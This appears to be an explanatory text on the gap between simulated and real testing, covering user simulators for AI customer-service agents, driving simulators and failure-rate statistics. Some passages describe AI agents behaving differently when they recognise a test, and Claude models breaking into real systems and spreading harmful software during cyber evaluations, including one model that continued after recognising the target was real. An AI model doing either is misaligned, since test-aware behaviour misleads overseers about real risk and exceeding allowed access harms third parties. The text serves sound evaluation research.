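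The best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across six scores. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of participants with each other. Most of DeepSeek-V3.1's shortfall comes from its communication style (45.1 against 87.4 for people) and its ratings of the agent (74.3 against 97.4).

A high index does not guarantee an accurate success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a calibration error of 0.081, as low as for people, but an index of only 60.3. DeepSeek-V3.1's calibration error was 0.119. Testers who want to know how often an agent will succeed should look at the calibration error first, and at the index if they care how the conversations go. Zhou and colleagues likewise advise reporting the components separately.

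They also found that participants' judgements of success often differed from τ-bench's. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failed, participants considered 70.6% successful, and of those it marked as passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither judgement is fully reliable, because τ-bench accepts only one final database state and a customer may not notice that the agent has changed the wrong record.

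### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested how much an agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. GPT-4o, as the agent, had a success rate of 67.0% across all 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer could therefore raise an agent's score by almost nine points just by changing the simulated customer.

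To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers chose 18 retail tasks that GPT-4o had attempted five times each, playing both agent and customer. They picked three tasks at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the simulated average was 50%. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%. The overall difference was less than five points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but the gap at each level of difficulty averaged 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

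The way the researchers selected the tasks probably explains part of the gap on the hardest ones. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 0.8⁵ = 33% chance of failing five times in a row, and the task is then counted as one where it never succeeds. The agent would succeed in some new runs even with the same simulated customer. This effect is unlikely to account for the whole 30.8%, and it does not explain the fall from 60% to 39.0%. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could shift either figure considerably.

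The agent also succeeded less often with black speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4% of tasks) than with white speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The calibration error was 20.3 points for the black speakers and 11.7 for the white speakers. A test with a single simulated customer gives one success rate for everybody, so it can't show this difference.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures but in only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was usually responsible. Developers who see only simulated failures may therefore work on the agent's tool use when the agent needs to handle confused or incomplete requests better. Some of the human errors may come from the experiment, since participants had to follow written instructions,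 whereas real customers know what they ordered.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that simulated customers were much more polite than people. Zhou and colleagues concluded that most simulated customers make the agent's task too easy, while Seshadri and colleagues found that they make some tasks look too hard. These results are compatible because the simulated success rate can be too high on average over 165 tasks and still be too low on some of them.

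The studies also differ in ways that could affect the size of the error. Zhou and colleagues tested a newer agent on retail and airline tasks. They kept only conversations that a language model judged to be properly role-played, which may have removed some confused customers. Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 18 tasks balanced by difficulty, and removed names and personality descriptions from the instructions. They found that simulated customers and people wrote messages of similar average length, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe the simulated messages as too wordy.

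No fixed correction works, as with takeover times from driving simulators, because the error depends on how hard the tasks are, who the customers are, which model plays them, and perhaps which agent is being tested.

### Making simulated customers more realistic

The simplest remedy is to change the instructions. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Across 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

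Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. When they told GPT-4o to use polite words sparingly, the calibration error fell by 6.2 points for Indian participants but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city improved the match with Indian participants by 7.9 points and worsened it with Kenyan participants by 8.6. Because each task had only five runs, some of these changes may be due to chance.

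Developers can also train a model on real conversations to simulate users. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that assistants appear to perform substantially worse with these models, and attributes this to weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. However, a lower success rate is not in itself evidence that a simulator is realistic. All four specialised models that Zhou and colleagues tested produced lower success rates than humans did, but they think this was because the models followed the task instructions poorly. UserLM-8B sometimes even introduced itself as the customer service agent.

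Another approach is to replay real usage. A recorded customer has the same limitation as a replayed cyclist, since the log contains only answers to the original agent's questions. If the new agent asks for the purchase date instead of the order number, a model has to supply the reply. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) therefore checks whether each replay preserves the real user's goals, constraints and persona, and whether the simulated conversations as a whole show the same patterns as the real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also compares the full range of behaviour, because a simulator can produce plausible individual replies and still leave out the unusual customers.

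Even a check of this kind can miss a serious bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* describes an experiment in which the simulated user gave one chosen agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and their ranking, but none of the three sets of checks examined detected the bias.

Some behaviour is absent from a simulation because the test does not allow it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulated customer in τ-bench cannot give up its goal, whereas a real shopper may decide not to buy. An operator model for a car has the same gap if it leaves out drivers who never respond. But allowing simulated users to leave may not be enough. In ConvApparel, a Google study of conversations about buying clothes, the simulated shoppers were told to quit if they became too annoyed, but they were still not fully realistic.

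### When an agent recognises a test

A language model can also detect signs that a situation is artificial. In the tasks that Seshadri and colleagues adapted, for instance, every customer had an email address ending in example.com, a domain reserved for examples. If an agent behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its results will create false confidence, even if the simulated tools and customers are otherwise accurate.

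Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of tasks that it takes for real and in 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the tests, the measured rate is:

0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.3%

A later version that recognises 90% of the tests would score 0.95% and appear more than twice as safe, although it would still break the rule in 5% of real tasks.

The share of tests that an agent recognises does not measure the size of this error, because an agent may recognise every test and still behave as it otherwise would. Testers need to run the same task with and without the cues that reveal it is a test, and compare what the agent does. They can look for recognition in the reasoning that many models write before acting, but these counts can be too low because a model may respond to a cue without mentioning it.

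### The evaluations that reached real systems

An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how three of the company's Claude models did this. Anthropic was measuring how well the models could attack computer systems, using test environments from an outside company, Irregular. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional network.

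According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Neither company noticed the access until July, although the earliest incident dates from April.

Anthropic began checking its records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In four of the six, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real website and mistook it for the target. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published harmful software in a public registry,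 and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason. In two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then talked itself out of the idea. It took the year 2026 on the system's calendar as proof that the environment was staged.
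- An internal research model concluded late in its run that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims. The false statement in the prompt supports this view, as does the company's finding that no model pursued a goal of its own. The four Opus 4.7 runs fit this view less well, because that model continued after it recognised that a system was real. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but acknowledges that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. It was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

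Mythos 5 judged the actual internet to be artificial, which also shows a problem with using a language model to score how realistic a test is. A model's rating of a mock environment as real or fake is weak evidence unless testers have also tried that model on real systems.

The platform also ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the company wanted to measure the models' capabilities. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a released product would do the same. Without the safeguards, the test also depended even more on the isolation of its network.

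Reading a random sample of 1,000 records would probably not have revealed the fault, because only six of the 141,006 runs were affected and the sample would have had about a 4% chance of including one. Anthropic lists more direct precautions, such as checking every route to the internet before a test begins, monitoring the logs while it runs, and telling the model which systems it may touch. Checking the routes would have exposed the wrong assumption.

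## Checking the simulator against reality

A driving simulator contains thousands of assumptions, most of them slightly wrong numbers, and engineers need to know which errors matter. They can find out by running the same scenario in simulation and in reality and comparing the results.

### A paired test of the braking car

Engineers first choose the quantity that the safety claim depends on. If the claim is that the car stops before it reaches a pedestrian, that quantity is the distance between them when the car has stopped. The appearance of the houses along the street matters only if it changes the detector's output.

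They then run the scenario on a track with a dummy, and record each step as well as the final distance. Suppose the real car stops 1.9 m short of the dummy, where the simulated car stopped 5.9 m short:

| Component | Simulation | Track | Effect on the distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detection | 25 m | 23 m | 2.0 m less |
| Delay before braking | 0.20 s | 0.25 s | 0.8 m less |
| Deceleration | 7.0 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² | 1.2 m less |
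| Distance left | 5.9 m | 1.9 m | 4.0 m less |

Both tests return a pass, but the simulated car stops 4 m shorter than the real one. At this speed, the real car will hit the pedestrian in any scenario where the simulated car stops with less than 4 m to spare. Half of the error comes from the detector, so engineers should start there.

Comparing only the verdicts, or even the final distances, can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose another simulator also detects the dummy 2 m too early, but brakes at 6.2 m/s² where the real car brakes at 7. At 15 m/s the weaker braking adds 2.1 m to the stopping distance, so the simulated and real cars stop in almost the same place. At 10 m/s it adds only 0.9 m, which leaves the simulator 1.1 m too optimistic. At 25 m/s it adds 5.8 m, which makes the simulator 3.8 m too pessimistic. Engineers who compare detection distance and deceleration separately find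 both errors in the first run.

Accurate components do not guarantee an accurate simulator. In their 2026 mapping of research on the reality gap, Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that timing, feedback and errors that occur together all affect how components interact. Engineers therefore first compare the simulated components with the real ones, then compare the verdicts of complete runs.

### Measuring how far two runs differ

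The simplest way to compare two trajectories is to measure the distance between the simulated and the real car at each moment and average the distances. By this measure, a simulated car that starts one second late and then drives at 15 m/s is off by 15 m the whole way, even if it follows the real car's path exactly.

The Fréchet distance ignores such delays. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. The distance is zero for the late car. The measure therefore suits a test of lane keeping, but not a test with a crossing pedestrian, who walks 1.4 m during the extra second.

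Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used two other measures in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The Skorokhod distance is the largest deviation in either position or time, so it equals 1 if two trajectories differ by 1 m at a single point or by 1 s throughout. Dynamic time warping aligns the trajectories as closely as possible and, in the version they used, averages the remaining distance. A 1 m overshoot at the end of a long run hardly changes that average, even though it may cause the collision that the test was meant to find.

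A common measure for detectors is the overlap between two outlines of the same object, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Testers can also count the frames in which the detector gives the same answer on real and simulated images, but some matches occur by chance. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of real frames and 90% of simulated ones, and the misses are unrelated, the answers still match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of frames. For a braking test, the distance at which the detector first finds the pedestrian and the longest gap between detections are more useful.

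### Repeating simulated cases on a track

Fremont and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, on a test track in California and in a simulated copy of the track. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian walked out, hesitated and walked on. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian.

The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. About 2% were unsafe. For the track tests, the researchers picked two unsafe cases, three safe cases that were close to unsafe ones, and two clearly safe cases. They ran each case two to five times with a dummy on a motorised platform. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to do about 25 runs.

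A two-by-two table shows how the verdicts compare:

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 | 3 (false alarms) |
| Safe in simulation | 1 (false confidence) | 14 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 19 of 23 runs (83%), but a simulator that labelled every run safe would have agreed in 17. Of the eight runs that were unsafe in simulation, five were also unsafe in reality, including one in which the car hit the dummy. One of the 15 runs that were safe in simulation was unsafe in reality, with the car coming within 1.94 m of the dummy, compared with 5.85 m in the simulation.

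These rates do not apply to the other simulated cases. Ten of the 15 supposedly safe runs came from cases chosen because they were close to unsafe ones, and all 23 track runs are compared with only seven simulated runs. Bounding the real failure rate from these counts requires further assumptions about how the testers chose the cases.

Fremont and colleagues also replayed Apollo's data to find the cause of each of the six unsafe track runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The other four were planning failures in which Apollo switched between yielding and going first. A better camera or lidar model would therefore have addressed only one of the six.

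### Separating the reality gap from chance

The track results varied widely from run to run. In one of the unsafe cases, the car hit the dummy in the first run and stayed more than 6 m away in the fourth. In another case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. If each case had been run only once on the track, the verdicts would have depended largely on chance.

Part of this variation came from the test equipment. The platform could not start itself at the right moment, so a person started it when a timer ran out. To remove this timing error, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from recordings of four track runs and used them to re-simulate each run five times.

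| Distance between trajectories, range over four track runs | Real run to simulations | Between simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.90–1.39 | 0.17–0.37 |
| Skorokhod | 5.05–10.88 | 1.11–3.67 |

By the first measure, each real run was more than three times as far from its simulations as the simulations were from one another. Variation within the simulator is therefore too small to explain the difference. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. The comparison lacks repeated real runs with identical timings, which would show how much the real car varies by itself.

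The simulator in this experiment always responds the same way to the same commands, so the differences between the five simulations must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator, which did not wait for each command. In 2024, Amini, Naseri and Nejati studied simulators that return different results for the same test. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite that work and stress that such variation is not the reality gap, although it makes the gap harder to measure.

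Repeated runs also keep testers from misreading individual verdicts. Suppose a scenario fails in 10% of runs, both in simulation and in reality. One simulated run and one real run will disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, even if the simulator is perfectly accurate. Testers should therefore compare failure rates over many runs. Even ten passes in a row are weak evidence, since they occur 35% of the time at this failure rate.

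### One model car in four set-ups

A paired test shows that simulation and reality differ, but not which simulated part causes the difference. In their 2025 experiment with a small model car, Lambertenghi and colleagues replaced the simulated parts with real ones step by step. Everything was simulated in the software-in-the-loop setup. The vehicle-in-the-loop setup added the real car's movement, and the mixed-reality setup added its real sensors.

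The tests covered two driving systems. The end-to-end system steered using camera images and had learned from 50 recorded laps of the first room. The modular system located obstacles by grouping neighboring points from a depth sensor.

The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches. The harder course had one obstacle in a bend and another just after the bend. A third course was in another room, with a different track, floor colour and background. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

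| Course and system | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harder, modular | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
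| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, the same simulator gave false alarms for the end-to-end system and false confidence for the other. In the new room, it gave false confidence for the end-to-end system instead. The simulator was neither consistently too strict nor consistently too lenient, so a company cannot carry over a correction from one driving system to another.

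The end-to-end system had learned from real images, which probably explains why it failed in the simulator, where everything looked different. The real background in the new room was also unfamiliar. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator hid this difference because its visuals stayed the same.

With so few runs, some of the contrasts could be due to chance. The modular system failed in four of its 16 runs in software simulation and reality, and all four were real runs. Chance alone would put all four failures in the real runs 3.8% of the time. For the end-to-end system on the harder course, the corresponding figure is 0.4%, so that contrast is unlikely to be due to chance. Two failures with the vehicle in the loop against four in reality is weak evidence of a difference, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven 30% of the time.

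The real failure rate of the modular system is also slightly uncertain because the researchers repeated the real test until they had at least four successes. The eighth and last run was therefore bound to be a success, so the true failure rate may be a little above a half.

Counting failures also leaves out where they happened. In mixed reality, the modular system hit an obstacle at the same place as in the real runs, although it left the lane at slightly different points. With the vehicle in the loop, it hit the other obstacle. The two failures out of eight were therefore partly different from the real ones, even though the count appears closer to the real result.

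### Finding the part responsible

To find out why the modular system failed, Lambertenghi and colleagues bypassed its obstacle detection by giving the planner the true position of every obstacle. They then repeated the harder course eight times in simulation and eight in reality. The car completed all 16 runs, and the Fréchet distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

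The planner and the steering therefore worked well enough for this course, both in simulation and in reality. The real-world failures came from perception, because obstacles appeared late in the sensor data. The simulation hid this problem because its sensor delivered ideal data. A company that routinely tests its planner with true positions will miss the same kind of failure, since those tests leave out perception.

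This method works only if the system has a point where engineers can insert the correct answer. An end-to-end network has no such point, but the four set-ups provide similar evidence. When the network steered a real car, all five runs still failed. It completed the course once it received real camera images with virtual obstacles added, so the simulated images probably caused the failures.

The simulated car also moved inaccurately, as separate tests with identical commands showed:

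| Measurement | Real car | Error in software-in-the-loop | Error in vehicle-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled at fixed throttle | 2.87 m | 0.87 m too far | 0.01 m too short |
| Radius of left turns | 1.79 m | 0.81 m too small | None |
| Radius of right turns | 1.14 m | 0.16 m too small | None |
| Braking distance | 0.18 m | 0.02 m too short | 0.05 m too long |
| Path through a sharp turn | Reference | 0.38 m off | 0.01 m off |

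The difference between left and right suggests that someone had tuned the simulated steering on right turns. The small errors in the last column are unsurprising because a vehicle-in-the-loop test moves the real car, though braking distance was less accurate there than in pure simulation. The throttle figures warrant caution because the researchers also report that the simulated car's average speed was 0.43 m/s too low, which is hard to reconcile with a car that travelled too far.

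These errors are large relative to the turns and distances involved, but they did not determine the verdicts. The modular system completed every run in which it had the true obstacle positions, even though the turning radius was wrong. The same errors could have caused failures on a narrower track.

### Why realistic images do not settle the matter

The researchers also measured how similar images from the different set-ups were to real ones, with 1 meaning identical. Simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. This is consistent with the end-to-end system's tests on the harder course, where mixed reality gave the correct result and pure simulation did not.

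But the simulated images looked just as artificial on the easy course, where the verdicts agreed in every run. The camera images made no difference to the modular system, which used only the depth sensor, so improving the appearance of the simulated floor and walls would not have revealed any of its four failures. The depth data did matter, and in the obstacle tests the simulated distances were wrong by 10 cm on average, compared with 3 cm in mixed reality.

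Mixed reality can also differ from reality, because the computer has to place each virtual object correctly in the real image. For a single obstacle 1.2 m away, the overlap between the virtual obstacle and a real one in the same place was 0.90. With two obstacles side by side at 1.6 m, the overlap fell to 0.29. A test with objects near the edge of the image can therefore give misleading results even with a real camera.

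The experiment used two driving systems and one model car in two rooms. The car lacked realistic suspension and weight, and the simulator's graphics were modest, which may have made the gap larger than it would be in an industrial simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems of a different magnitude in full-size vehicles, but did not test this. Their results are good evidence that each kind of error can occur, but do not establish how often it occurs on public roads.

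### Simulators that disagree

Engineers who cannot afford many track tests can compare two simulators with each other. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues connected a system that warns drivers about pedestrians to two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and ran the same search for failures in both.

The scene was deliberately simple, with one car on a straight street and one pedestrian crossing from the right. The search varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, starting point and direction. It found dangerous scenarios in both simulators, but the simulators differed notably in which tests violated the safety requirement and in how the car and pedestrian moved. The only consistent result about when the warning system fails was that it probably violates the requirement when the car drives faster than 72 km/h.

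A company with only one of the simulators would have had no reason to doubt the rest of its results. Where the two simulators disagree, at least one must be wrong, but Borg and colleagues had no real-world tests to show which. They recommend using several simulators and basing test goals on measures that depend less on a simulator's inner workings.

Keeping only the most common result from repeated runs can hide real failures. In their experiment, Pro-SiVIC sent new data every 0.04 s, and the program that received it missed about one message in five, so the researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and kept the most common values. This is a sensible way to remove the effect of a fault in the test equipment. But if the car's own software reacts too late in 2 runs out of 20, the most common verdict is still a pass.

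Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, tested three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using two simulators, Udacity and BeamNG, neither of which is designed to copy a particular car. They searched for difficult roads in each simulator, ran those roads in the other, and reported a failure only if it occurred in both. The combination predicted failures better than either simulator alone.

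However, the failures it predicted occurred in a third simulator, a digital copy of a small electric car that Biagiola and colleagues used in place of the real one. The study therefore does not show that two simulators predict real failures better than one.

Whether testers should demand agreement depends on which error they want to avoid. Suppose each simulator finds 80% of the scenarios that fail in reality and raises a false alarm in 10% of the safe ones, and the two make their mistakes independently:

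| Rule | Real failures found | False alarms among safe scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 80% | 10% |
| Report a failure if both fail | 64% | 1% |
| Report a failure if either fails | 96% | 19% |

Requiring both simulators to agree on a failure before reporting it reduces false alarms but increases false confidence. For a safety check, it is better to report a failure when either simulator shows one, provided there is time to investigate the extra alarms. If both simulators make identical mistakes, for example because they use the same tyre model, all three rows are 80% and 10%, and the second simulator adds no information. Testers should therefore find out which maps, physics engines and sensor models two simulators share before treating their agreement as evidence.

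### Training and testing in the same simulator

When developers train a system in the same simulator they later use to test it, training and testing share all of the simulator's errors. Suppose a program learns to brake a car on a simulated road where the car can always decelerate at 7 m/s², and it earns a higher reward for not slowing down too early. At 15 m/s the car needs 16.1 m to stop, so the program learns to start braking 17 m from an obstacle. It then passes every test in that simulator with 0.9 m to spare. On a real road where the car can decelerate at only 6 m/s², it needs 18.8 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle.

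The simulator would have done less harm if it had only been used to test a program developed elsewhere. A program that starts braking at 25 m, for example, would stop in time on both roads. Training in the simulator, however, pushes the system towards whatever earns the highest reward, including manoeuvres that only work because the simulator is wrong, and these manoeuvres then pass a test in the same simulator.

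Perception has the same problem. Biagiola and colleagues trained or fine-tuned their networks for each simulator they used. This avoids the false alarms that unfamiliar images caused in the model car experiment, but the tests cannot show how a network reacts to images unlike its training images, which it will encounter on a real road.

Developers can reduce the risk by testing in a second simulator whose road grip, delays and sensor models come from separate measurements. They should also keep back some real data to check the simulator, because if engineers adjust it until it reproduces ten track runs, a good match with those runs proves little. For learned simulators, Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise recommend keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to train the driving system and the simulator.

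### Correlating the success of robot policies

Researchers who build robot arms often have several policies to compare, which are programs, usually learned, that turn what the robot senses into movements. The researchers can run each policy on the same tasks in a simulator and on a real robot, then calculate how closely the two sets of success rates correlate.

A high correlation supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. Take four policies:

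| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 60% |
| D | 80% | 80% |

The correlation is 1 and the simulator ranks the policies correctly, so a developer can use it to choose policy D. But the simulator underestimates how often policy A fails. The policy fails half the time in simulation and four times out of five in reality.

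The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. A simulator can easily separate policies that succeed 20% and 80% of the time, which is enough to produce a high correlation, but it may still be useless for choosing between two that succeed 78% and 82% of the time. Real tests may not settle that choice either, because with 50 attempts, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

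Average success rates in simulation and reality can also match even when the simulator predicts the wrong result for every task. For example, a policy might pick up cups only in the simulator and cloths only in reality. If both tasks are equally common, it succeeds half the time in each setting. Comparing the results task by task reveals the mismatch.

Training a policy in the test simulator can make even the simulated ranking of policies wrong. If one policy trained in that simulator and the others trained on real recordings, it may rank first in simulation by exploiting simulator errors that do not exist on the real robot. Researchers should therefore report what each policy was trained on, and check whether simulated and real performance still correlate among policies that never trained in the test simulator.

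### What researchers compare and what they neglect

The mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality for cars, selected from 4,195 publications. All 235 are in English and date from 2018 or later. Of these, 103 try only to reduce the gap, 56 only measure it, and 76 do both.

Research focuses mostly on what a simulation looks like. Eighty-four studies deal only with perception and 51 only with the scenario, compared with 21 on how the vehicle moves. No study had localization as its main subject, though seven included it among their aims. Only two modelled the timing of the car's computer.

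Nearly all the studies report some kind of check, and 132 compare simulation directly with reality. The measures they compare are often only distantly related to whether the system passes or fails. Sensor or perception measures appear in 107 studies and driving behaviour in 96, but vehicle dynamics appear in only 37 and safety outcomes in 34. Just eight studies report how often the system passed or failed, or how often a person had to take over.

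Few studies trace an error from its source to its consequences. Nine studies combine at least three of these four kinds of measure, and only three combine all four. Even those three may not show that a sensor error changed the car's behaviour and so reversed a verdict, because a study can report all four measures without linking them. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not record how many studies establish that link. Their counts also weight every study equally, regardless of how many runs it compared.

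Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of paired simulated and real runs that report the full two-by-two table and separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass mark. The separation matters because nearly any simulator gives the right result when a car stops with 20 m to spare. Researchers cannot easily build such a collection from existing work because 188 of the 235 studies released no code, data or other test material.

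## Working out how much confidence simulated tests support

Whoever approves an automated car needs to know how often it will fail in real use. An estimate from simulation contains two kinds of error. Sampling error arises because testers run only some of the possible scenarios, and it shrinks as they run more. Model error is the difference between the car's failure rate in the simulator and its failure rate in reality, and it stays the same however many runs they add.

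Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, illustrate the problem with invented figures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The difference of 1.15 percentage points has a standard error of 0.88 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Even an unlimited number of simulated runs would reduce the standard error only to 0.81 points, because the remaining error comes from having just 500 real scenarios.

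### What a series of passes shows

Suppose a car fails in a share p of all scenarios, and testers draw n scenarios independently at random. The probability that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out every value of p that would make such a clean series less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

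p ≈ 3/n

After 300 passes the failure rate is therefore at most about 1%, and after 3,000 passes at most about 0.1%.

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse than human drivers, a company would need 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) = 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. If one death occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

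Waymo's total of 270 million driverless miles is close to the 275 million the rule requires, but the rule assumes no deaths and equal risk on every mile. Waymo has changed its software and service areas over those miles. Miles with a safety driver or on a few chosen routes are even weaker evidence, because they may not predict how the car performs alone across a whole city, as Understanding Robots points out.

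In simulation, n is the number of independent random draws. Repeating a scenario does not increase n if the simulator and the software always give the same result. Runs from a search for failures do not count towards n either, because the search selects scenarios instead of drawing them independently at random.

The rule also bounds the failure rate only in the environment where the tests ran. In the model car experiment, the modular system completed all eight simulated runs on the harder course. With so few runs, 3/n is too rough, and the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 31%. The real car failed in four of its eight runs. Running 1,000 simulations without a failure would have lowered the bound to 0.3% without changing how often the real car failed.

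### Adding the failures that the simulator misses

When the real car fails in a scenario, the simulated car either fails too or passes. The real failure rate is therefore the sum of two probabilities:

P(real failure) = P(both fail) + P(simulated pass and real failure)

Both cannot fail more often than the simulated car fails, which gives an upper limit:

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulated pass and real failure)

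Testers can bound the simulated failure rate with simulated runs alone, but they need paired tests to bound the rate of missed failures. Suppose they have a million simulated runs without a failure and 300 paired tests in which the two verdicts always agreed. The 3/n rule gives upper bounds of 0.0003% for simulated failures and 1% for missed failures, or 1.0003% in total.

| Clean simulated runs | Paired tests without a disagreement | Upper limit on the real failure rate |
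|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 1.0003% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 300 | 1.0000003% |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.0103% |

Confidence in the total is lower than confidence in either part. Each bound can be wrong up to 5% of the time, so at least one can be wrong up to 10% of the time, and the total holds with at least 90% confidence. Because simulated runs take little effort, testers can require 99.9% confidence for the simulated part. This raises its bound only to 0.0007% and brings the overall confidence to 94.9%.

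The calculation also requires testers to draw the pairs at random from real use. Suppose wet nights make up 5% of driving and the testers ran all 300 pairs in other conditions. The simulator could then miss a failure on every wet night, and the real failure rate could be about 6%. Pairs that testers chose because they were close to failure, as in the Californian track tests, do not meet the requirement either.

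In the example with 300 pairs, the simulation adds nothing if the simulated car passed every time. Because the verdicts always matched, the real car also passed all 300 runs, which is enough to bound its failure rate at 1%. The two-part limit becomes useful when the simulated car sometimes fails. Suppose it fails in 2% of a million runs, and the 300 pairs include six real failures, all of which the simulator predicted. The limit is then about 3.0%, compared with about 3.9% from the real runs alone at nearly the same confidence.

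A company may want to keep its 300 pairs after a software update and repeat only the simulated runs. That assumes the simulator misses no more failures of the new version than of the old one. The model car experiment gives a reason to doubt this, because one simulator raised false alarms for one driving system and missed the failures of the other.

### Weighting rare scenarios

Simulating random trips wastes most runs on uneventful driving. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on a wet night in one trip out of 100,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 10% of these cases. Random trips would then include an average of one such collision per million. Testers can instead simulate this situation 1,000 times, count about 100 collisions, and multiply that 10% rate by 1/100,000 to get the same estimate of one collision per million trips.

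Importance sampling extends this idea to any mix of scenarios. Testers draw the difficult ones more often than they occur and give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If scenario x has the probability p(x) in real use and the testers draw it with the probability q(x), the estimate from n runs is:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed runs

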